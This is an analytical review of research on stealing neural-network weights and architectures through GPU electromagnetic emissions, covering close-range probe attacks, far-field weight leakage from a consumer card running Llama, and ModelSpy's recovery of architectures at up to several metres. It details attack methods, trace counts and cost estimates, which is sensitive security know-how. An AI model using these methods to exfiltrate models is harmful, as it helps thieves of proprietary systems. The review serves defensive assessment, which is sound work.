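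The survey was more pessimistic about approximate copies. It added random errors to the weights of several networks and found that MobileNet, for example, needed a correlation of 0.9994 between the true and altered weights to keep its accuracy above 77.8%. Qaiss and colleagues studied the errors that a simulated attack makes. Many of these disappear during the computation, either in rounding or because the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Their method is more realistic, so small errors are probably less of an obstacle than the survey suggests. Getting enough information about the deeper layers is the larger problem.

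Their results may still overstate the difficulty for some targets. They simulated only 16-bit floating-point weights, and 8-bit integers may be easier to recover. They also used only one moment per weight in each trace. Combining moments as Kraken does might reduce the number of traces needed, although Kraken recovered only one layer.

### Recovering the architecture at close range

With a probe on the chip, an attacker can often recover the architecture that these weight attacks require. Sixteen of the 27 attacks in the survey recovered at least part of an architecture. On simple processors, an attacker can often count the layers by looking at a trace, because each type of layer has its own pattern of power use. A layer's running time also shows roughly how many neurons it has. GPUs do so much in parallel that counting layers this way often fails, so attackers depend more on knowing how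 people usually design networks.

The survey describes how Maia and colleagues (2021) did this for a GPU. They first estimated each setting of each layer, such as the size of its kernels, and then looked for the whole numbers xᵢ that minimise

Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

where xᵢ* is the first estimate of setting i. The settings also had to fit together. One layer's output must be the right size for the next layer's input, for example, so a good estimate for one layer can correct a bad one for its neighbour.

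Unusual designs can defeat such methods. All the architecture attacks in the survey assume that kernels are square. The survey compared a 1 × 4 kernel with a 2 × 2 one on an FPGA board. Both use four multiplications at each position, and on a 224 × 224 image they fit into 49,504 and 49,729 positions, less than half a percent apart. The traces looked almost the same, and an attacker who considered only square kernels would probably choose 2 × 2. The timing differed slightly, so an attacker who had recorded both shapes on their own board could tell them apart.

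### What a distant attacker would lose

Kraken's close-range attack needed a good deal of help, and distance takes away only some of it.

The most serious loss at a distance is access to the exposed chip. The Orin Nano's silicon has no metal lid, so Kraken could photograph its layout in infrared light and place the probe over the chosen part of the GPU. A distant antenna receives signals from every part at once. A better antenna wouldn't separate them, because the parts are millimetres apart and the wavelength at 920 MHz is 33 cm. Modelling more threads might make up for some of the loss. In Kraken's test, the four processor blocks running the first layer used the same weights on different inputs, so an attacker could in principle predict the signal from each block and add the predictions together. That would work only if the blocks stayed in step or the attacker could work out the timing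 differences between them.

The team also fixed the GPU's clock speed, which a distant attacker can't do. A busy GPU may hold a steady speed by itself, but the BarraCUDA team found that the clock speed varied even at the Jetsons' top settings, and they had to align their traces by matching patterns. They started each recording when the first layer appeared in the measured signal, so they needed no timing signal from the board. This could also work from across a room if the start of the layer still stood out from the noise.

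Choosing the inputs matters because each stored result in Kraken's test depended on four weights, which together have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The team set three of the four inputs to zero so that the result depended on only one weight, which left 256 candidates. An attacker can choose inputs from any distance if they can send them to the model, perhaps as a customer of the service that runs it. An eavesdropper without an account can't choose the inputs and may not know them. The method is also hard to apply beyond the first layer, because the attacker doesn't directly control what later layers receive. The Kraken team say it won't work on language models. A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, so a user can't set some of them to zero.

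The small network makes the attack easier than it would be against a real target, whatever the attacker's distance. A larger network spreads its work over more of the GPU and has more layers to recover. But a distant attacker can still buy the same hardware and practise on it.

No one appears to have published weight recovery from a data-centre accelerator, even with a probe on the chip. BarraCUDA argues that its attack would extend to data-centre GPUs if the attacker scanned each processor block, perhaps with several probes recording at once, but it doesn't test this. Newer close-range work has also been limited to small boards, such as the Raspberry Pi that Alhalawani and colleagues used.

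## Weight leakage measured at up to one metre

For their far-field experiments, Horvath and colleagues replaced the small board with a desktop PC. It ran Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. They removed the PC's glass casing and placed an antenna 25 cm from the chip, and later moved the antenna to 100 cm with glass in between.

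The measurements required no changes to the card, which is the main attraction of working at a distance. An attacker would have to remove a 4090's heatsink to put a probe on the chip, and the card might then overheat and shut down during the attack or suffer permanent damage.

The disadvantage is a much blurrier signal. The receiver took in a band only 2 MHz wide around the core clock frequency of 2,565 MHz, so it merged everything that happened within about half a microsecond. The core clock ticks about 1,300 times in that period, and the GPU can do thousands of multiplications per tick.

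### Tokens and batches

Language-model servers often process several requests in a batch. In the team's recordings of a batch of 32, the first of the blocks that let an eavesdropper count tokens took the longest, which the team partly attribute to caching. A model also has to process the whole prompt before it produces its first token, so that block's duration probably reveals roughly how long the prompt was. Larger batches took longer too, but not in proportion to their size. To work out a batch size from a duration, an eavesdropper would have to practise on the same card and software.

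An attacker within range could collect this information without statistics and without any help from the operator. The team's other results needed both.

### Detecting inputs and weights

The team tested whether the signal depends on the input by running a t-test on 50,000 traces, comparing a fixed input with random ones. They found large differences throughout the first layer. But they had changed every token at once, which changed most of the data passing through the chip. An eavesdropper would have to tell one realistic prompt from another, which is harder, and the team didn't try it.

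To test for weight leakage, the team changed a single weight out of about a billion. Each layer of a language model has three matrices, W_q, W_k and W_v, that help compute how the tokens in a text relate to each other. The team compared a fixed value with random values for the first weight of W_q in the first layer, and detected a difference with 300,000 traces. In a second experiment, they did the same for the first weight of W_k, using a batch of 128 and an antenna 25 cm away with no glass in between.

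Because the timing varied slightly, the team had to align the traces at several points and combine the results, which increases the risk of a false positive by chance. That is less likely to explain the result because the team found leakage in two separate experiments.

But the difference may not come from the multiplication that uses the weight. Changing one weight in the first layer alters the data used in every later step, and the test also picks up those changes. If the random values were often much larger than a normal weight, the later changes could be considerable. The signal would still depend on the weight, but a correlation attack on the original multiplication might fail.

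The team also filled each batch with 32 or 128 copies of the same input, so the weight had the same effect in every copy and the effects added up. In a batch of 32 unrelated requests, the effects would be as likely to cancel as to add. The combined difference would be smaller by a factor of about √32, so the test would need about 32 times as many traces, or nearly ten million.

The source of the signal is also uncertain. With the batch of 128, monitoring software showed the core clock running at 2,865 MHz, but the team picked up almost nothing at that frequency and still found leakage at 2,565 MHz. They suggest that the clock jumps between the two frequencies.

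### A correlation attack on one weight

The most ambitious far-field experiment tried to recover the value of a weight. When Llama runs on this card, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies eight inputs by eight weights and stores only the sum:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

The team gave the attack all the inputs and the first seven weights, leaving only w₈ to find. For each candidate value, the attack predicted bit flips the same way the close-range attack did.

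They used 4,000 different inputs and ran each one 500 times, which makes 2 million traces before averaging. The antenna was 100 cm away, behind glass. They attacked the eighth weight in each of the three matrices:

| Matrix | Rank of the correct weight among 5,106 candidates |
|---|---|
| W_q | 0 |
| W_k | 4 |
| W_v | 11 |

The candidates are values in bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which the model stores its weights. The team describe them as all values with a magnitude between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, but that range contains 8,520 values. The figure of 5,106 fits a lower limit of 10⁻⁶. The discrepancy hardly matters, because weights below 10⁻⁶ in magnitude have almost no effect on the model.

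An attack that needs 2 million traces implies a correlation of about 0.004 in a single recording, by the rule of thumb N ≈ 28/ρ². The close-range attack on the Orin Nano implied about 0.017, though the two chips and number formats differ too much for an exact comparison.

At 25 cm without glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million at 100 cm through glass. By the square law, the attack should need 16 times as many traces at 100 cm as at 25 cm, even without the glass. The comparison is consistent with that factor, but also with a much smaller one. The team changed the distance and the glass together and didn't report the ranks at 25 cm, so their results can't show how quickly the signal fades with distance.

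### Could luck explain the ranks?

If the method did not work, the correct weight would appear at a random place on the list. It would have about a 0.24% chance of ranking in the top twelve of 5,106, and about a one in 77 million chance of doing so three times in a row.

That calculation assumes the team tried only three weights and reported them all. They present the results as examples, so they may have tried more, but selection probably can't explain the results. Even if they had tried 100 weights in each matrix and shown the best, luck would put all three in the top twelve only about 1% of the time. The eighth weight is also a natural choice, since it's the last in its group.

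More importantly, they don't explain how they chose the moment in the trace. If a trace has 1,000 independent moments and the experimenter reports the one where the correct weight ranks highest, luck alone would produce three results this good about three times in four. A real attacker couldn't choose the moment that way without already knowing the weight. A simple control would be to load a different value into the same place and see whether that value ranks highest instead.

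The weight leakage is probably real, since the t-tests and the correlation attack both point to it. But the attack's success rate is very uncertain, because the correct weight ranked first in one of three cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. An attacker trying to recover millions of weights would need to know that rate more precisely.

The thief would also need to know which candidates came ahead of the correct one, which the ranks alone don't show. If the eleven candidates ahead of the correct value for W_v were close to it in value, picking the top one would cause an error of a few percent at most. If some had the opposite sign or were ten times too large, the error could do much more damage.

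### Why prompts can't isolate a weight

Every weight-recovery attack in the survey by Horváth and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows the inputs. Knowing seven of the eight weights in a sum is a much bigger advantage. An attacker who knows none of the weights faces eight unknown products at once, and trying every combination would take 5,106⁸, or about 5 × 10²⁹, guesses.

Horvath and colleagues describe a shortcut. If the attacker holds the first seven inputs fixed and varies only the eighth, the first seven products always add up to the same unknown number, c:

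s = w₈x₈ + c

The chip stores c in 32 bits, so the attacker can guess c and w₈ together. That takes at most 2³² × 5,106 guesses, or about 2⁴⁴. The attacker then repeats the process for each of the other weights.

Someone attacking an image-recognition network can do this by choosing the pixels, but a language model's user can't, because each token has a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. Suppose a model with two-number embeddings converts "cat" into (0.3, −1.2) and "dog" into (0.7, 0.5). Switching between the words changes both numbers, and no prompt changes just the first. Llama 3.2 1B uses 2,048 numbers per token. The shortcut would require thousands of tokens whose embeddings agree in seven particular places and differ in the eighth, and a trained model is extremely unlikely to have them.

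The 2⁴⁴ figure therefore describes an attack that nobody can run on a language model just by choosing prompts. The team mention using a laser to force some of the chip's bits to a constant value, but that requires access to the bare chip, and they doubt it's practical. Without the laser, an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. The team haven't done this even at close range, partly because it's unclear exactly how the hardware adds up its intermediate results.

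In the far-field experiment, the changes in c didn't matter because the attack could use the seven known weights to calculate c for every input.

### The LoRA argument

Horvath and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the changes that a developer has made with LoRA to an open-weight model such as Llama. Anyone can download the original weights, so the attacker doesn't need to steal those by radio.

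A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights, W₀. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in W₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead left W₀ as it was and trained two much smaller matrices, A and B, that add a correction:

h = W₀x + BAx

Matrix A condenses the input into a short list of r numbers, and B expands that list back to full length. (The number r is usually called the rank, but it is called the width here to avoid confusion with the rank of a guess.) If W₀ is 2,048 by 2,048, it contains 4,194,304 weights. With a width of 16, A and B together have 65,536, or 1.6% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the file a developer has to store for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

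A and B together are known as an adapter. The argument for stealing only the adapter applies to close-range attacks as well.

However, the far-field experiment didn't test it directly, because the three weights the team ranked belong to Llama itself, not to an adapter. The multiplications by A and B are much smaller than the one by W₀, and nobody seems to have measured how well an antenna can pick them up. Knowing the base model also doesn't supply the seven known weights, because all eight weights of A that go into one sum are secret.

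Adapters have also changed since 2021. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which include W_q, W_k and W_v. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports much better results from adapting the layers between the attention steps, which contain most of a model's weights. If a developer follows that advice, the adapter's most important weights will be of a kind the far-field experiment didn't cover.

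### When the adapter is merged into the model

The extra multiplications slow a model down slightly, so Hu and colleagues suggest calculating W = W₀ + BA once, before deployment, and running the model with W. The chip then never handles A or B separately, so an eavesdropper can only pick up signals from W, in which almost any weight may differ from its public value.

Developers sometimes merge an adapter into the base model and sometimes keep it separate. *S-LoRA*, a 2023 paper, describes servers that keep adapters separate so that many customers can share one base model. Thinking Machines note that widely used serving software now supports this. A machine that runs a single customised model has less reason to keep the adapter separate, so an attacker listening to an office PC is more likely to face a merged adapter than an attacker listening to a shared server.

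An adapter keeps the structure that makes it small even after it is merged. With a width of 1, BA works like a multiplication table. If the top row is 2, 4, 6 and the second row starts with 3, the rest of the second row must be 6 and 9. At width r, r rows and r columns determine everything else, provided that the numbers where they cross are independent of each other. For the 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with a width of 16, that means 65,280 entries, about as many as A and B contain. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) uses the same structure to recover an unknown base model, instead of the adapter, from several merged models made from it. But that method starts with complete copies of the merged weights, which a side-channel attacker doesn't have.

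Rounding is the main difficulty. Around 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00003 to a weight leaves it unchanged. If most of an adapter's corrections are that small, rounding erases many of them in the merged model and distorts the rest. The attacker would have to recover many more than 65,280 entries to average out the rounding errors. Each entry would also have to be exactly right, because choosing a neighbouring value could cause an error as large as the correction itself, so ranks of 4 and 11 wouldn't be good enough.

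Merging also helps the attacker, because each merged weight is probably close to a public value, which might leave five plausible candidates instead of 5,106. Eight weights with five candidates each have only about 390,000 combinations, so the attacker could search them all without controlling the inputs. But the candidates would be close together and many of their predicted signals would overlap, so the attack would probably need more traces to separate them.

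The LoRA argument therefore still holds in theory after merging, but the attacker's problem becomes too little precision instead of too many guesses. Nobody appears to have tested either version at a distance.

### An estimate of the gap to a stolen model

The order-of-magnitude estimate below uses a public adapter for Llama 3.2 1B, Jeesup's *llama32-1B-rte-bf16-lora-seed42*, which fine-tunes the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The adapter modifies four matrices in each layer and has 3,407,872 weights, which corresponds to a width of 16.

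| Step | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recording at 1 m | 2 million runs at 20 ms each | 11 hours |
| Recording at 6 m | 36 times as many runs | 17 days |
| Guesses for one weight | The team's upper bound of 2⁴⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| Guesses for the adapter | 3,407,872 weights | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Guesses for a secret model | A trillion weights | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

The attacker can use the same recordings for every weight, and the recording times look manageable if all the weights, including those in deeper layers, are as easy to recover as the one from W_q. But the attacker would also have to get the target to run 4,000 chosen prompts 500 times each, or 18,000 times each at six metres, and the operator might notice.

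The six-metre figure also assumes the square law. The true number could be much lower because of noise from the rest of the GPU, or much higher because of a wall or poorly aligned traces.

It is harder to judge whether the number of guesses is practical, because that depends on how fast the attacker can test them. BarraCUDA took six minutes per weight to compare about 35,000 candidates with roughly 12 million traces. At that speed, one machine would take about two years to compare 2⁴⁴ guesses with 4,000 averaged traces for one weight, and over six million years for the whole adapter.

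Horvath and colleagues argue that 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight doesn't make the attack impractical for someone with enough computing power. That's reasonable for a handful of weights. Even with machines a thousand times faster, recovering the whole adapter would take more than 6,000 machine-years, which a very large data centre could complete in several months. Few attackers would spend that much on an adapter that probably cost far less to train.

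Adapters vary enormously in size. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with around seven billion weights, has about 2.5 million weights at a width of 1 and 81 million at a width of 32. Thinking Machines found that a width of 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for each answer. The TinyLoRA method in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) can reduce an adapter to a single trained number.

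The formula in the table may not apply to an adapter with 13 numbers, although it would give a small number of guesses. TinyLoRA combines its trained numbers with fixed random matrices and spreads them across the model, so none of them has to appear on the chip as an ordinary weight. An attacker would have to work out each number from its combined effect on many weights, and would also need to know the random matrices.

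Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, also makes the search easier, because an 8-bit weight has at most 256 possible values. Horvath and colleagues add that common quantisation methods scale each block of weights so that the largest one takes the highest or lowest possible value. The attacker therefore knows one value in each block in advance, though not which weight has it.

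The table omits the largest obstacle to a theft because more computing can't overcome it. The 2⁴⁴ bound depends on holding seven inputs fixed, which can't be done through prompts. The estimate of what a theft would require therefore assumes a method that nobody has yet found.

### The team's verdict and their reasons for publishing

Horvath and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They call the far-field attack a proof of concept of limited practical use, and say that extracting a whole model is difficult even at close range, mostly because of the computing it takes. They expect more traces to improve their results, and think that an attacker farther away would probably need a specialised antenna.

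The researchers' stated aim was to show that an attacker may not need unrestricted access to the hardware to observe leakage that depends on the weights. They did not set out to steal the weights. Earlier weight-recovery attacks all required unrestricted access, so a defender could reasonably have treated a locked computer case as sufficient protection. The far-field results make that assumption less safe, even though nobody can yet exploit them.

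Adnan Siraj Rakin, a security researcher at Binghamton University, makes a more general case for such work on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects. Rakin argues that researchers study attacks before criminals think of them so that defences can be developed. Rakin also writes that no existing side channel can recover the exact weights of large language models "scalably and predictably".

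Rakin recommends looking for coarser information about the weights, such as how many are zero, how many bits each one uses, or whether each is positive or negative. An attacker could combine this with ordinary training to build a model that behaves like the original. The far-field experiments didn't test for any of these. The first two usually apply to a whole layer, and a layer's signal lasts far longer than a single weight's, so an antenna may be able to pick them up from farther away.

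## Model architecture recovered from several metres

Researchers first used GPU emissions at a distance to spy on users rather than to recover models. In a 2022 paper, Zhan and colleagues could tell which of 50 popular websites a user had opened. Browsers use the GPU to draw pages, and each page makes the GPU switch speeds in its own pattern. From six metres, the longest distance their office allowed, their classifier identified the right site 93% of the time for an Nvidia card and 78% for an AMD card in an all-metal case. On one card, they could also time keystrokes as little as 30 milliseconds apart. Such timings help an attacker guess passwords, although the team couldn't tell which keys the user had pressed.

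Holding the GPU's speed constant removes that pattern, but on Nvidia cards it made the leak worse. A new carrier appeared at an eighth of the memory's data rate, and its strength varied with the amount of data moving in and out of memory. In tests at up to one metre, the new signal raised the classifier's accuracy on one card from 64% to 89%.

### Reading layers by eye

A neural network keeps a GPU busy enough to stay at one high speed, so the same carrier appears without anyone changing the settings. In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, published the same year, Liang, Zhan and colleagues used this carrier to identify the layers of two image-recognition networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, from two metres away, and again with a 16 cm office wall in between. They picked out the layers by eye. A convolutional layer appeared in the signal as a burst of spikes, then an arc, then a gap. A fully connected layer, in which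 every input affects every output, appeared as an even band.

A layer's length on the trace indicated its settings. With a 224 × 224 input, a layer with 64 kernels of size 3 × 3 lasted about 27,500 samples, and one with 128 lasted about 52,800. Repeated measurements varied by fewer than 300 samples either way, so a single recording could easily separate the two.

Less computation doesn't always make a layer faster. Doubling the stride, the step by which a kernel moves across the image, cuts the work to about a quarter. But with a 96 × 96 input and 64 kernels, it made the layer last more than twice as long, 12,300 samples instead of 5,400, probably because the software switched to a different method of calculation. An attacker therefore can't work out the settings from a formula alone and needs measurements from a similar machine.

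Clairvoyance was preliminary work and reported no overall accuracy. The team had trouble telling brief layers apart, such as pooling and activation, and couldn't distinguish the layers at all when the images were only 28 × 28 pixels.

### Why layers are easier to recover than weights

Liang and colleagues couldn't recover weights, and ModelSpy doesn't attempt to. The main reason is that a single multiplication is much shorter than a layer. The networks that Xiao and colleagues tested had about 15 layers on average and took 0.12 seconds to run, so a typical layer lasted about 8 milliseconds. Their receiver took 8 million samples a second, or 64,000 during one such layer. If the noise is independent from one sample to the next, averaging across the layer cuts the noise variance 64,000-fold with a single recording. A multiplication is over before the next sample arrives, so an attacker has to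 record 64,000 runs to get the same reduction.

The signal is also bigger, because a change of layer shifts traffic across the whole memory system.

Designers also choose each layer's settings from a small set of options. Liang and colleagues found that popular image networks mostly use three kernel sizes, two strides and five numbers of kernels, which makes 30 combinations for a layer. By comparison, the far-field attack on a single weight had to rank 5,106 candidates.

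Because of these advantages, ModelSpy needs far less recording time, using one run of the model compared with two million in the far-field weight experiment.

### How ModelSpy works

Xiao and colleagues used their own neural network to interpret the recordings instead of reading them by eye. Training it was the hard part because it needs thousands of recordings with every moment labelled, for example as "convolution, 3 × 3 kernels", but a radio recording doesn't show where one layer ends and the next begins.

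The team got most of the labels from inside the GPU. On a machine the attacker controls, Nvidia's profiling software can log memory traffic and record which layer is running at each moment. The logged traffic rises and falls at nearly the same times as the radio signal, and a script can collect the logs without supervision. The team generated 2,820 architectures, some altered versions of well-known networks and others random. For each GPU model, they trained the system on memory logs from 2,300 of these, then on radio recordings from another 260, and tested it on the remaining 260. It labelled 97.6% of each recording correctly on average, compared with 92.5% when trained without the memory logs.

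During an attack, the software cleans up the recording and reduces it to one value every tenth of a millisecond. The network processes the whole recording at once, because a faint stretch is easier to identify when the stretches around it are clear. It assigns a layer type to each moment and estimates settings such as kernel size. Since a layer covers many moments, the system uses the most common estimate for each layer.

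It isn't clear why the signal appears at 5 GHz, where the team listened. The memory clocks of all five cards run above 6 GHz, but the same network produced a detectable pattern anywhere from 5 to 6 GHz. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to sudden changes in memory traffic, which spread energy to either side of the clock's frequency. But by their formula, that energy is ten billion times weaker one gigahertz from the clock than ten kilohertz from it, so another part of the card may be producing much of the signal. Until someone identifies the source, it will be hard to predict which other hardware leaks in the same way.

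### Accuracy, distance and walls

The five cards were consumer models from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series, and the antenna was normally one metre from the computer. "Layer types" in the table is the paper's "segmentation accuracy", the share of the recording that the system labels with the right type of layer. "Layer settings" is the share of hyperparameters, such as kernel sizes, that the system identifies correctly.

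| Condition | Layer types | Layer settings |
|---|---|---|
| All five cards | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| RTX 3060 Ti alone | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| At 5 metres | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Through wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Through glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Through concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Wi-Fi router 2 metres from the target | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Wi-Fi router 1 metre from the target | 88.4% | 80.7% |

All the rows after the first are for the RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 test networks in each condition.

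Accuracy drops sharply beyond five metres. At seven metres the system labelled 42.3% of the recording correctly, although under the inverse-square law the signal's power falls by only about half between those distances. The team consider the attack effective up to six metres but do not say what accuracy they count as effective.

An attacker could probably extend that limit somewhat by combining recordings, since each result comes from a single run and a model in use runs repeatedly. A better antenna would also help. In a preliminary test with a dish antenna, the attack worked from more than ten metres, though the paper reports no accuracy for it.

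The walls made little difference, but the team don't appear to have combined a wall with a long distance. Zhan and colleagues measured losses of 4.3 to 8.6 dB through about 15 cm of concrete. By the inverse-square law, that is equivalent to moving the antenna 1.6 to 2.7 times as far away, which would cut a six-metre range to roughly two to four metres. Concrete also usually absorbs more at 5 GHz than at the lower frequencies Zhan and colleagues used.

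The number of images the target processes at once may affect the attack more than the wall does. Xiao and colleagues had their target process between 64 and 784 images at a time, which makes every layer last longer. A self-driving car, one of their example victims, has to react to each camera frame as it arrives. If ResNet-101 took 0.1 seconds for 64 images and the time shrank in proportion, one image would take 1.6 milliseconds, and ModelSpy would have 16 values from which to reconstruct a hundred layers. The time would shrink less than that, because GPUs handle single images inefficiently. Liang and colleagues could also still recover layers at two metres when their target processed single images of 96 × 96 pixels. But nobody has published ModelSpy's accuracy on one image at a time.

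### How complete is "complete"?

Xiao and colleagues say that ModelSpy can extract a model's "complete architecture". It estimates every part, including the number of layers, their types and their settings, but some of those estimates may be wrong.

The 97.6% figure gives more weight to long layers. A network might have five convolutional layers of 20 milliseconds each and five activation layers of 1 millisecond each. A system that mislabelled every activation layer would get half the layers wrong but still score 95%, because it would be right for 100 of the 105 milliseconds.

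Edit distance is a better measure. It counts how many layers someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the recovered list into the true one, divided by the length of the true list. ModelSpy averaged 0.14:

| Network family | Edit distance |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.046 |
| VGG | 0.079 |
| BERT | 0.093 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.20 |

The team count normalisation and activation steps as separate layers, so a standard ResNet-101 has about 340, and an edit distance of 0.20 means nearly 70 corrections.

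The recovered settings also contain errors. If each setting has a 94% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting 20 settings all right is 29%, and for 50 settings it is less than 5%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 260 test architectures the system recovered without a mistake.

The list of layers could be much worse at five metres. The ModelSpy paper gives no edit distance there, but it does give one for a baseline with similar segmentation accuracy. The baseline adapts the method from *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), the close-range GPU attack by Maia and colleagues described earlier. On ModelSpy's recordings it got 87.1% of the labels right, almost the same as ModelSpy at five metres, but its edit distance was 0.49, or about one correction for every two layers. ModelSpy's list at five metres isn't necessarily that bad, because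 the two systems may make different kinds of mistakes.

Even a perfect list of layers would not show how they all connect. ResNets contain shortcuts that carry data past several layers and add it back in later. ModelSpy can identify the addition, but it outputs a simple sequence, so the attacker has to use design conventions to infer where each shortcut began. ModelSpy also has difficulty with anything absent from its training data, such as kernels with an even width. The 260 test architectures were new to it, but they came from the same families and random generator as the ones it had trained on. A company's unusual design, the kind most worth stealing, would be a harder test.

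Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that an attacker doesn't need a perfect copy. They reconstructed four networks from radio signals and trained them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Each came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. This shows that the recovered designs work well, but it is weaker evidence that they match the originals, since many different designs do well on CIFAR-10.

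### Profiling on a different machine

The headline results also assume that the attacker has practised on the right hardware and software. Maia and colleagues argued that different kinds of layers leave different physical patterns "regardless of implementation or hardware". That seems to be correct, but the patterns themselves change from one system to another:

| Training and target | Layer types | Layer settings |
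|---|---|---|
| Different card, same generation | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| Different card, different generation | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Trained on PyTorch, target uses TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Trained on TensorFlow, target uses PyTorch | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Trained on both libraries, target uses PyTorch | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Trained on both libraries, target uses TensorFlow | 95.0% | 91.5% |

The team tested two software libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow. The figures for different cards are averages over every pairing in the team's results. Pairings within a generation averaged 91.6% for layer types on RTX 30 cards and 85.5% on RTX 40 cards. (The paper's text swaps these two figures.) In the worst pairing, a system trained on an RTX 4060 Ti and used against a 3060 Ti labelled only 60.3% of the recording correctly.

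Training on both libraries almost entirely solves the software problem. Zhan and colleagues had found something similar when identifying websites. A classifier trained on Linux recordings was about 4% accurate on the same card running Windows, and one trained on Windows recordings was about 6% accurate on Linux, where guessing would give 2%. A classifier trained on both systems was 64% accurate, as good as one trained for Windows alone.

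Buying more cards should help in the same way. Consumer GPUs are cheap compared with a valuable model, and the attacker can collect most of the training data automatically. The low accuracy between generations therefore mainly adds to the attacker's costs, provided that the attacker can find out which card the target uses or is willing to train on many. But Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether training on several cards produces a system that works on one it wasn't trained on.

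They also appear to have used only one card of each model, so the best results come from training and testing on the same physical card. A real attacker would have to train on another card of the same model, which might radiate a little differently and would probably sit in a different case. The results for different cards of the same generation suggest that performance would drop only modestly. Measuring the drop directly would require only a second card, and the result would better indicate how well a real attack would work than the 97.6% does.

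### What a stolen architecture is worth

To measure the benefit to an attacker, Xiao and colleagues used reconstructed architectures to fool image classifiers. As with the road-sign stickers, the attacker alters an image until it fools a stand-in model, and the attack succeeds if the image also fools the victim model. They report that ModelSpy raised the success rate by an average of 22.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 percentage points on CIFAR-100.

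The baseline for those gains is weak. The paper calls it an ensemble of substitutes, which would normally mean designing each altered image to fool several stand-ins at once. But its scores equal the plain averages of the scores for five individual stand-ins, apart from rounding. It therefore represents an attacker who picks one of the five at random. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Victim | ModelSpy's architecture | Average of five stand-ins | Best stand-in with a different architecture |
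|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 17% | 17% |
| VGG | 49% | 31% | 40% |
| ResNet-34 | 64% | 42% | 60% |
| ResNet-101 | 56% | 41% | 56% |
| Vision Transformer | 59% | 24% | 20% |

An attacker who always used the best all-round stand-in would do better than one who picked at random. ModelSpy's advantage over that attacker falls to 17.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. It has no advantage for ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, because ResNet-34 is an equally good stand-in.

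Most of the gain comes from AlexNet and the Vision Transformer, the two victim models least like the others. Knowing a network's general family seems to matter more than knowing every layer. If so, ModelSpy's errors are less important, and a much cruder attack, perhaps from farther away, could provide much of the same benefit.

An attacker who can send the victim even a modest number of test images has an alternative to the antenna, which is to try all five stand-ins and keep the one that works best. For every victim in the experiment, the best stand-in would have been the one with the victim's own architecture, and it would have done about as well as ModelSpy. The antenna is more useful when the attacker can't send test images, or when the victim's design isn't among the obvious candidates. All five victims were well-known designs, so the experiment didn't measure the antenna's benefit for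 less obvious designs, where it is likely to be greatest.

The team didn't test the other uses they suggest for a stolen architecture, copying a model's behaviour and identifying records in its training data.

### Language models

Xiao and colleagues expect the method to extend to large language models. They reconstructed variants of BERT, an older and smaller language model, fairly accurately. They also show recordings from a Llama model and one they label "ChatGPT". They say the main components are detectable in these recordings, but they didn't reconstruct either model. They leave models that run across several GPUs for future work.

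Language models should in one respect be easier to recover than image networks, because most are a stack of nearly identical blocks. An attacker has only a few numbers to find and can use the other blocks to correct a mistake in one. With a probe against a Raspberry Pi, Alhalawani and colleagues could see all 16 blocks of Llama 3.2 1B in the trace of a single token. Nobody appears to have published the same result from several metres away.

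### The case for calling it practical

ModelSpy's receiver and antenna fit in a 20-litre backpack. The attacker needs no account or software on the target and doesn't have to know the type of model or the size of its inputs. Recording takes a fraction of a second and leaves nothing in the computer's logs, and if the recording is poor, the attacker can come back the next day. Most of the failures in ModelSpy's tests have an obvious remedy, such as more training data, another card to practise on or a larger antenna.

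These are advantages over attacks that need a sensor inside the computer, but they don't show how often ModelSpy would work against a stranger's machine. In every published test, the researchers controlled the target and chose its workload.

ModelSpy won a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS 2026, a leading computer-security conference, and attracted some press coverage. Popular Science's headline, *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*, overstated the evidence, since the targets were consumer graphics cards and the attack doesn't involve breaking into anything. The article itself makes clear that ModelSpy can't recover weights.

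No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The team released their code and recordings, so others can check the main accuracy figures and the results for distance and walls, but not the tests across different cards or the attacks on image classifiers. Rerunning the analysis on the same recordings also can't show whether the attack works on another machine.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have commented publicly on ModelSpy. When Zhan and colleagues reported their findings in 2022, Nvidia replied that it was looking for ways to reduce emissions from future products. AMD told them that its engineers had found no effective fix.

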